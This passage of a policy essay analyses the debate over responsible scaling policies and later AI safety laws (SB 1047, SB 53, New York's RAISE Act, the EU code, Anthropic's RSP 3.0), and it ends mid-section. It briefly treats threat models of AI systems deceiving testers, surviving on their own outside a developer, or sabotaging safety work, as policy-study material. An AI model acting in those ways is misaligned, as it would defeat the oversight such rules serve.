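Hubinger's plan distinguished tests of whether a model could do something harmful from tests of whether it would. For models that might be capable of seizing control from people, he wanted RSPs to state that no adequate safety test yet existed. Developers would have to stop there until they understood a model's internal workings well enough to rule out deception. Hubinger thus agreed with the critics that developers should bear the burden of proof at the highest levels of ability, but the critics wanted that burden to apply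 from the start.

Below that point, Hubinger's plan relied on capability tests, which he thought testers could make reliable with fine-tuning and careful engineering. A critic answered that new ways of getting more out of a model appear unpredictably, and that a model with tools can do far more than the same model alone. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated his claim, but thought such methods generally added little compared with scaling. His answer is less convincing now, because improvements made after pretraining have become a much more important source of new capabilities.

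Another defender worried that a safety-before-scaling rule might be circular. Researchers may need to study a more capable model to find out whether such models are safe, and the rule forbids them to train one until they know. This is a serious difficulty for any rule that demands direct evidence about the next model, but it was less pressing in 2023 than it sounds, because researchers still had plenty to learn from the models they had. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, thought those models could teach them a huge amount about AI safety.

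### Thresholds without probabilities

Campos's second complaint was that RSPs never stated how much risk they allowed. Anthropic's policy said an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company. Campos pointed out that this could mean a one in ten chance or a one in a thousand chance. If the model did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had judged badly or been unlucky.

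The capability thresholds had a similar gap. In one of METR's examples, a developer should worry once a model lets most people with a life sciences degree work on biological weapons as effectively as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model did this for only 10 per cent of these graduates. He saw no way to answer without a stated limit on the risk, such as a 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity.

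He proposed that developers start with such a limit, search systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate the likelihood and severity of each danger, and keep adding protections until the total fell below the limit. Developers would then test the model to check the estimates. He also wanted an independent panel to estimate the yearly chance that a state would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chance that somebody would use the stolen model to build a weapon. When he asked some forecasters and safety researchers, they put the yearly chance of human extinction from such a model at several per cent, and as high as 5 per cent. This was an informal survey of people he knew, so it is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

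Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, viewed the same thresholds more favourably. He valued that Anthropic had named test results that would force it to act. He put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 per cent. But he called the tests extremely rough and wanted a clearer connection between their results and the actual risk.

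Campos was right that it is hard to hold a company to account under a policy with no risk limit, but a number would have helped little at the time. Christiano's confidence and the answers Campos collected both rested on personal judgement, and a company could have chosen whichever estimate let it proceed. That is a reason to have someone other than the developer make the estimate. Campos also noted that nuclear engineers had little data when they began estimating the risk of rare accidents, and he thought that an industry became more careful through practice, which is a reason to start early.

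### Could Anthropic's policy cause a pause?

Some critics doubted that Anthropic would ever have to stop scaling, because the ASL-3 security measures were a list of tasks it could finish whenever it chose, regardless of what its models could do. For ASL-4, Anthropic had promised only to publish a definition and the requirements for that level. Hubinger answered that if a model reached ASL-3 before the security measures were ready, Anthropic had committed to stop scaling until they were. He agreed that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause. During the dispute, a prediction market gave about a 35 per cent chance that Anthropic would pause for at least a month.

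The critics' forecast looks better in hindsight, since Anthropic dropped the promise to define ASL-4. But by its own account, the company had the ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them. Hubinger could fairly say that the threat of a pause had made it prepare in time, as an RSP is supposed to do.

Campos also criticized the competitor clause METR had offered developers. He called it the "white knight clause" and argued that every AI company already thinks of itself as the responsible one. METR's condition was that a company using the clause warn the authorities, but Campos thought this would be a weak deterrent because a company would use the clause only where the state was failing to act. Anthropic had adopted a weaker version of the clause.

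### Voluntary policies and stricter law

The critics most feared that governments would see "responsible scaling" and conclude that the problem was under control. Campos expected companies to promote a weak version of the idea by arguing that pausing was unrealistic. He thought policymakers would struggle to tell it from a strong version because the differences were technical. He wanted developers to rename their RSPs "voluntary safety commitments" and state in each that it was not a basis for public policy. He also suggested that companies promise to adopt adequate measures if all their large rivals did the same under reliable enforcement.

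The defenders, by contrast, expected RSPs to make regulation more likely. Hubinger thought that governments could easily act once most companies had made a commitment and a reckless minority had not, and that early successes would build support for stricter measures. Christiano agreed that regulation would become more likely, and wrote that he would otherwise have had significant reservations about RSPs. Karnofsky thought that if the public wanted tougher rules than companies did, lawmakers would treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If there was no such demand, he thought an industry standard that at least included conditional pauses would be a major gain.

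Lawmakers did build on the company frameworks, which partly supports the defenders. It remains unclear whether the resulting laws are weaker than they would have been without the frameworks, as Campos feared. He had also doubted that voluntary policies would become stricter over a few years. Anthropic's policy changed quickly, and by May 2025 some of its commitments were weaker than in the first version.

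Christiano went furthest in quantifying the benefit, suggesting that a very good, well-implemented RSP might cut the risk by a factor of ten. A commenter on his essay found this estimate wild. He thought that the outcome depended mostly on how hard it was to make AI systems safe, and that an RSP would delay development by a few years at most. He estimated that even a strong international treaty would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe only from about 60 to about 50 per cent. Christiano replied that the pause would have to be much longer if the problem proved extremely hard, and that he was assuming international regulation. His tenfold estimate therefore applies to RSP-style rules that governments enforce worldwide, and does not support leaving the matter to companies.

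### When a pause should end

Aguirre wanted the pause to happen first and to end only when somebody had shown that the next systems were safe. He argued that the 2023 letter responded to a race towards ever larger experiments without reasonable assurance of safety, not to any particular dangerous ability. He objected to the assumption in RSPs that a pause would end "once" the right protections were in place, because those protections might prove impossible. A company that pauses until it believes its model is safe also faces the commercial pressure that made it scale in the first place, so Aguirre wanted developers to satisfy an outside body before they continued.

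Hubinger replied that a pause needs a condition for ending it, and that anyone who has such a condition can write it into an RSP. He argued that those without one wanted a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic, but that even they could ask for an RSP with thresholds nobody could meet. He considered calls for a pause too vague for companies or governments to act on, while "enact an RSP" was a concrete request. He also thought an RSP would be easier to get accepted, because its strictest requirements applied only to future models, and people give up future profits more readily than present ones.

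Hubinger is right that a strict enough RSP would, on paper, do what Aguirre wanted, but this does not answer Aguirre's point about who decides. If the company writes the condition, judges whether it has met that condition and can amend it, competition affects all three decisions. Hubinger wanted governments to make RSPs mandatory, which would reduce this problem, though he hoped to achieve this through the companies. The charge of vagueness was fair for the March letter but much less so for the institute's October policy, which named thresholds, approvals and the bodies that would grant them.

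Karnofsky shared much of Aguirre's view of the danger. He put the chance of a disaster, such as a world run by misaligned AI, at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and in the current way. If the decision had been his, the world would have followed a stricter safety-before-scaling rule than the institute's, immediately pausing work on more capable general models, the best AI chips and important new algorithms. Work would have resumed in small steps, each taken only when it was clear how to do so with negligible risk of catastrophe, a process he thought could take decades.

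Karnofsky defended RSPs because he doubted that the world would adopt such a pause and feared what it might adopt instead. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve chips and algorithms, and progress would be extraordinarily fast when the ban ended and they could use all those improvements together. A rule with loopholes might drive out cautious developers and leave only the less cautious ones. He thought that a US law against runs above the current size, lasting until scientists could put limits on the risk, would probably still be good, but that an executive order the next president was likely to cancel would probably be bad. He held both opinions with little confidence.

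An RSP, by contrast, could win over people who thought the danger distant or imaginary, since it would restrict them relatively little if the danger never appeared. Karnofsky called this a robustly good compromise. Critics pointed out that it was a compromise only with people less worried than he was, and he confirmed that he had meant this. Some of those who were more worried saw no reason to compromise with companies whose work might kill them. Their moral objection is strong, but it does not show how they could have won anything better in 2023.

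### What both sides accepted

The exchange was heated, but the two sides agreed on several points. Hubinger told Campos that existing RSPs were insufficient and that he doubted anyone really disagreed about that. Christiano and Karnofsky both wrote that regulation was necessary and should be stricter than what companies would choose for themselves. Both also believed that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that included chips would reduce the risk further. Campos approved of rigorous tests of what models could do and of safety requirements that companies had to meet before continuing. Few people firmly defended the name "responsible scaling policy", and Christiano conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 per cent risk of extinction "responsible".

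They disagreed most about politics and timing. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic impact to give lawmakers many opportunities to improve weak rules. Campos thought the danger would arrive before lawmakers had time to improve them. If Campos was right, the first rule had to be nearly good enough, and an RSP did not meet that standard.

### The burden of proof with invented numbers

The argument over the burden of proof is partly about error rates. The following figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose developers propose 1,000 training runs, of which 100 would produce a dangerous model. Under an RSP, a capability test misses 30 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Under a safety-before-scaling rule, reviewers wrongly accept 5 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly reject 40 per cent of the safe ones.

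| Invented example | RSP | Safety-before-scaling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs that go ahead | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Safe runs halted | 90 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Dangerous share of the runs that go ahead | 30 of 840 (3.6%) | 5 of 545 (0.9%) |
| Needless share of all halts | 90 of 160 (56%) | 360 of 455 (79%) |

The stricter rule stops 25 more dangerous runs and 270 more safe ones, or 10.8 extra needless halts for each additional dangerous run stopped. Those needless halts are a small burden if each means a few months' delay and a dangerous run could kill thousands of people, but a large one if most of the "dangerous" models would do only modest harm. The stricter rule also has a political drawback, because almost four in five of its halts are needless. Karnofsky worried that a pause might end early because people felt its supporters had cried wolf.

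The number of extra needless halts for each dangerous run averted depends heavily on how common dangerous runs are. With the same error rates, it is 1.2 × (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the share of runs that are dangerous. This comes to 1.2 if half of runs are dangerous and about 119 if only 1 per cent are. Two people who agree about the quality of the evidence can therefore still prefer different rules if their estimates of p differ.

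This assumes that the stricter rule relies on better evidence. If its reviewers also miss 30 per cent of the dangerous runs, it stops none of the 30 dangerous runs that an RSP lets through, and it still halts 270 more safe runs than the RSP does. This was a real possibility in 2023, when much of the available safety evidence came from capability tests. A test that failed to bring out a hidden ability would have misled the people applying either kind of rule.

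A developer with an RSP could also use a more cautious test. If it lowered the threshold for flagging a run until the test missed only 5 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of safe ones, the RSP would give the same results as a safety-before-scaling rule, and the burden of proof would matter only for runs with no usable evidence. Suppose there were 100 such runs, 10 of them dangerous. An RSP would let all 100 proceed until the next test, while a safety-before-scaling rule would stop the 10 dangerous runs but also halt the 90 safe ones.

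Aguirre acknowledged that nobody might be able to show that the next generation of systems was safe. In the example, reviewers who accepted no evidence would halt all 1,000 runs. These include five dangerous runs and 540 safe ones that the safety-before-scaling rule in the table would allow, or 108 safe runs for each dangerous one.

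## From California's SB 1047 to the laws now in force

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required a safety check at the start of a training run. Legislators had to turn the idea of checking safety before scaling into duties a court could enforce. Over the next seven months they removed most of the check, and the governor then vetoed the amended bill.

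### The check in the bill as introduced

The California State Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill's first version, applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024 or whose developers could expect similar performance on common benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute had used the same compute figure for its third level. Wiener believed the largest existing models had used only about 10²⁵ operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

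Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and possible modifications to the model after training.

The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and comparable threats. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

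Developers cannot easily rule out a capability in a model that does not exist yet, and the bill spelled out only one way to do it. A developer could make a positive determination if the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe. That earlier model had to either fall below the bill's threshold and plainly lack hazardous capabilities, or already have a positive determination.

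Suppose one company trains the most capable model so far, tests it thoroughly and makes a positive determination. A second company that plans a weaker model can cite the first model and begin training. This route was useful to companies behind the frontier but nearly useless to the company at the front, which had no such model to cite and whose next model was the one most likely to have a new dangerous ability.

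The developer would have made the determination itself and certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, but would not have needed the office's approval. This differed greatly from the Future of Life Institute's policy, which would have required a national authority to approve a safety plan before training at this scale.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to protect the weights against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut the model down completely. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, name senior staff to carry it out and give the state a copy. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the safeguards would prevent the disasters on the list, and it had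 to specify the tests and results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability.

The developer also could not begin training if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, the bill's term for the listed disasters. After training, the developer had to test the model and try again to make the determination. If the developer still could not make it, it needed safeguards before release, and it could not release the model at all if an unreasonable risk remained.

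If a developer lacked safety evidence, SB 1047 would have let it train the model with safeguards in place and stopped it only if the risk was unreasonable. The bill gave no probability or other measure of unreasonable risk, so it would have left much of that judgment to the courts.

### The "catch-22" and other objections

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the check was impossible to satisfy, because developers have to train a model to test it and the bill would not let them train it until they had established that it was safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing that April, replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to decide whether it could establish that the model was safe, and if it could not,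 it could still proceed once it had adopted the protections. The committee thought most developers would probably be in that position.

The committee was right about the text. Its answer also shows that the determination itself would have done little to restrict frontier training, since the committee expected most developers to fail the check and train anyway. The separate ban on training when there was an unreasonable risk was stricter, and a weaker form of the coalition's objection does apply to it. Developers would have had to use forecasts and the record of earlier models to judge a model's risk before they could test it.

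Wiener thought forecasts could support part of this judgement. He told the committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, although its performance on any single task is less predictable. Tests suggested that models at the time lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so nobody could rule out such capabilities in a much larger model without testing it. This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to test. It gives less support to a determination before training, because the dangerous abilities in the bill are abilities to do particular tasks, which Wiener considered harder to predict.

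The committee also quoted the Center for New American Security, a think tank, which warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. The committee pointed out that leading companies had already promised the White House to test models before release and protect the weights, so the bill would make some of those promises legal duties.

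The industry coalition also said the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year and wrongly equated size with risk, since a small model might be more dangerous than a large one. It objected to having to follow all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices that nobody had yet settled, and wanted the state to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its standards. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, said the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about imaginary threats and to guard against whatever third parties might do with a model.

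The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the claim that the threats were imaginary but accepted some of the complaints about vagueness. It asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used" and conceded that the bill relied heavily on the word "reasonable". The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but considered it too weak in places. It wanted to require independent audits, because companies "should not be grading their own homework", and to drop the $500 million minimum, which it thought developers could hardly assess in early tests.

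### What the amendments removed

The California State Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April, made the determination optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption", which described its function more accurately. A developer that could exclude hazardous capabilities could claim the exemption and avoid most of the duties. Developers that could not, or chose not to try, were subject to those duties. The bill still barred developers from starting a training run if there was an unreasonable risk.

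The April text also had a trigger that accounted for better algorithms. It covered any model trained with enough compute that a developer could expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, the estimate in Anthropic's own policy, a developer in 2026 would need only 10²⁶ ÷ 2.8², or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, for the same performance. The bill would therefore have covered a training run of that size in 2026.

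By June the bill no longer contained the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill with the committee's proposed amendments, placed the risk assessment after training and before use or release. Before training, developers still had to make preparations, mostly security, a shutdown capability and a written protocol. The committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime and would forbid the use of a model only in extreme cases.

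The same amendments limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. This moved the trigger in the opposite direction from the April text, because computing power tends to become cheaper and a fixed dollar threshold then allows more of it. If 10¹⁸ operations cost a dollar, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, a developer can use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applies. From 2027 a state body could change the compute figure, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from a later adjustment for inflation.

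The committee also doubted whether a developer could answer for what others did to its model. Under the bill, responsibility moved to the company doing the fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the original training data. The original developer would therefore have had to vouch for its model under a very wide range of possible changes.

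LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August. A late version, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". Under the earlier wording, a developer would have been answerable for the quality of its evidence about the model. Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, under which a court asks whether the developer behaved as a careful company would.

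| Version in 2024 | Before training | Before use or release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Decide whether a positive safety determination is possible; if not, adopt protections; no training under an unreasonable risk | Test again; no release under an unreasonable risk |
| 16 April | The determination becomes an optional exemption; the bar on training stays | Much the same |
| June, with committee amendments | Security, shutdown capability and a protocol that gives reasonable assurance | Assess the risk; no commercial or public use under an unreasonable risk |
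| Late text | Security, shutdown capability and a protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | Assess the risk; no use beyond training and evaluation, and no release, under an unreasonable risk |

The later text was stricter than the June version in two ways. It banned any use of an unreasonably risky model beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, including internal use by the company. It also required yearly independent audits from 2026, two years earlier than the June version did.

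In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely it had followed the protocol and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The court could also have compared the protocol with those of companies with similar models. This comparison would have put pressure on a company that was more careless than its rivals, but very little on an industry in which every company was careless. Under the bill, however, none of these considerations was conclusive.

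### Penalties and court orders

The legislature also swapped the conditions for fines and injunctions. Under the February text, the state attorney general could seek a fine for any violation. The maximum was 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. But a court could grant an injunction, or order the developer to delete the weights, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

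Under the late text of the bill, a court could impose fines only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat, but it could issue an injunction without either. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that a court could, for example, order a developer to fix an egregious security weakness before it continued selling access to the model. Maximum fines were now a percentage of the cost of training compute. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

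The change had an advantage for a rule meant to prevent disasters, because an injunction can stop a dangerous release, while a fine comes too late. However, the attorney general would have had to learn of the danger in time and persuade a judge that the law required action. A company that neglected its protocol but avoided harm by luck would also have paid no fine.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

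Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large system.

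Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". But he wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's criticism of the compute trigger was partly right. Developers can get similar performance from very different amounts of compute, and the April text's performance test, which would have partly addressed this, had been removed. But a law that misses dangerous small models can still be useful for dangerous large ones, so his argument supports extending the bill as much as vetoing it.

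The point about high-risk settings is weaker. It applies to a system that screens job applicants, where most of the harm depends on how people use it, but not to a model whose weights a thief could steal, or one that could help with a weapon whatever its owner intended. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi objected that this approach would let companies develop unsafe systems and then restrict their use, with no way to enforce the restrictions.

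Months before the veto, legislators had removed the requirement for a safety determination before training, and the veto message did not mention it. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a governor would reject such a check, though the amendments are better evidence that it was hard to keep one in a bill.

### SB 53 and the published framework

A year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the law's main elements as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

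SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use and how they protect their model weights. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment, but they do not have to show that the risk is acceptable. The law does not require an equivalent summary before training.

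The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A developer's framework must address the risks that meet this definition, but the definition does not set a maximum probability for them. Campos found the same gap in company policies in 2023.

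State officials learn about incidents and some of what happens inside the companies. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the bill's official digest, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters. The attorney general enforces the law. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

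That fine is only 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. An earlier version of the bill had allowed a fine of $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of late changes. Those changes also made some incidents reportable only if they caused harm, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

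The bill also lost a requirement for independent auditors to check whether developers followed their own protocols. In an earlier version, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these audits would have begun in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, another law firm's summary, confirms that the final law contains no mandatory audits. The attorney general must therefore depend heavily on what companies report and what their employees disclose.

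### New York's RAISE Act

Other states have also taken up the subject, including Illinois with SB 315. New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way as California's bills, but within a single year. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban similar to the one in the final version of SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced the ban with duties modelled on SB 53.

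As amended, New York's act places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework, with thresholds they choose themselves, and follow it, but they do not have to prove anything to the state before training. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

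### The European rule on when to proceed

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of such models in the EU must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are binding and have applied to new models since August 2025.

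The act describes the duties only briefly. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, details how a company can meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain why a given tier would be acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail.

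Under the code, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures to reduce them and reassess them before continuing. Missing evidence therefore counts against the company, as it does under a safety-before-scaling rule. None of the American laws described above has an equivalent requirement.

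The code is weaker than this sounds for three reasons. First, the company writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. It sends its framework and a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them, but the company does not need the office's permission to release the model.

The timing is also looser than the word "develop" suggests. The code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. During development, the company can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. A company could therefore begin a large pretraining run without fully assessing the model it expects to produce.

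Finally, the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other companies must show this some other way. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. The Commission would have to find a breach of the act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is therefore doubtful that the Commission could fine a company merely for continuing a training run that the code required it to stop.

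The Commission has much stronger powers once a model is on the market. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act let the Commission use these powers from 2 August 2026, but gave providers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

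| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act, with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, with reasons that the AI Office can question |
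| Proof of safety before training | None | None | No full assessment; the code bars further development unless the company finds the risk acceptable |
| Duty at release | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Complete a full assessment and report to the AI Office |
| Who checks | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
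| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Why the American laws enforce the company's own policy

To require a level of safety, a legislature must define it, and in 2024 nobody could give California a figure or a test that experts accepted. The Senate Judiciary Committee left the guidance in SB 1047 open-ended partly because Wiener did not think it possible to specify it in full while the field was changing. Companies, however, already had written frameworks. A court can decide much more easily whether a company did what it promised than whether a model is safe enough, and companies find it harder to object to duties they wrote themselves.

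However, such a law is hardest on the company that promises the most. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to halt training at a certain threshold, while a rival's commits it only to consider further safeguards. If both continue training past the threshold, California can fine the first for violating its framework but probably not the second. The first developer can avoid the fine by weakening its framework beforehand, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

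Publication restrains companies somewhat, because employees, customers and rivals can see when a promise becomes weaker. SB 1047 would have gone further, since under its late text a court could have treated a lax protocol as evidence that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, even if the developer had followed it perfectly. The European act comes closer to this than the American laws do, because its duty to reduce systemic risks does not depend on what a company has promised, and the AI Office can find a provider's framework too weak.

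## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the end of its unconditional pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, eight weeks after California began requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. It dropped the company's promise to stop scaling whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models. Anthropic now commits to a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing.

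Anthropic has since amended the policy three times. Version 3.1, from 2 April, reworded the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and is the latest version Anthropic lists. In mid-November, Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) found nothing on the policy page dated later than August's risk report, so version 3.3 was probably still in force in December.

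### What the company promises and what it recommends

Earlier versions had one set of requirements, which Anthropic imposed on itself. Version 3.0 separates the plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
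| A model significantly helps expert-backed teams to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; propose ways for governments to detect such threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| AI systems have enough access and ability to sabotage the company's work in ways that raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Describe the systems, their behaviour and the monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do so |
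| AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers top-tier states, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

The recommendations come close to a safety-before-scaling rule. Each developer would have to argue that its systems were safe, and Anthropic thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide whether the argument was good enough. But Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

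Anthropic's own column mostly lists work it will do and information it will publish. In the two weapons rows, Anthropic promises a standard of protection but does not say it will halt a model if the protection fails. For known weapons and for sabotage, it also says it expects to meet the industry recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for future models in advance because it had found this too rigid. It now uses the term ASL only for protections that already exist. The weapons thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has removed the threshold for a model that could replace a junior AI researcher.

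### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Two new documents are meant to keep pressure on the company. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, says they are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. The company may change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot meet it.

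One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The bounties provided a real test against an outside benchmark, but other goals were much less demanding. The company completed one in April by writing an internal report on data retention.

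Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all the models it has released and any internal model it judges to pose significant additional risk, including any that does large-scale research fully autonomously. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose.

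The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any decision to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust ordinarily only receive the report, but they must also approve it if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role.

External review is compulsory only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has a public version that omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive has already approved the report, so a critical review can embarrass the company, but the policy does not require the company to wait for it.

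### Appendix A, clause by clause

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". It has three clauses.

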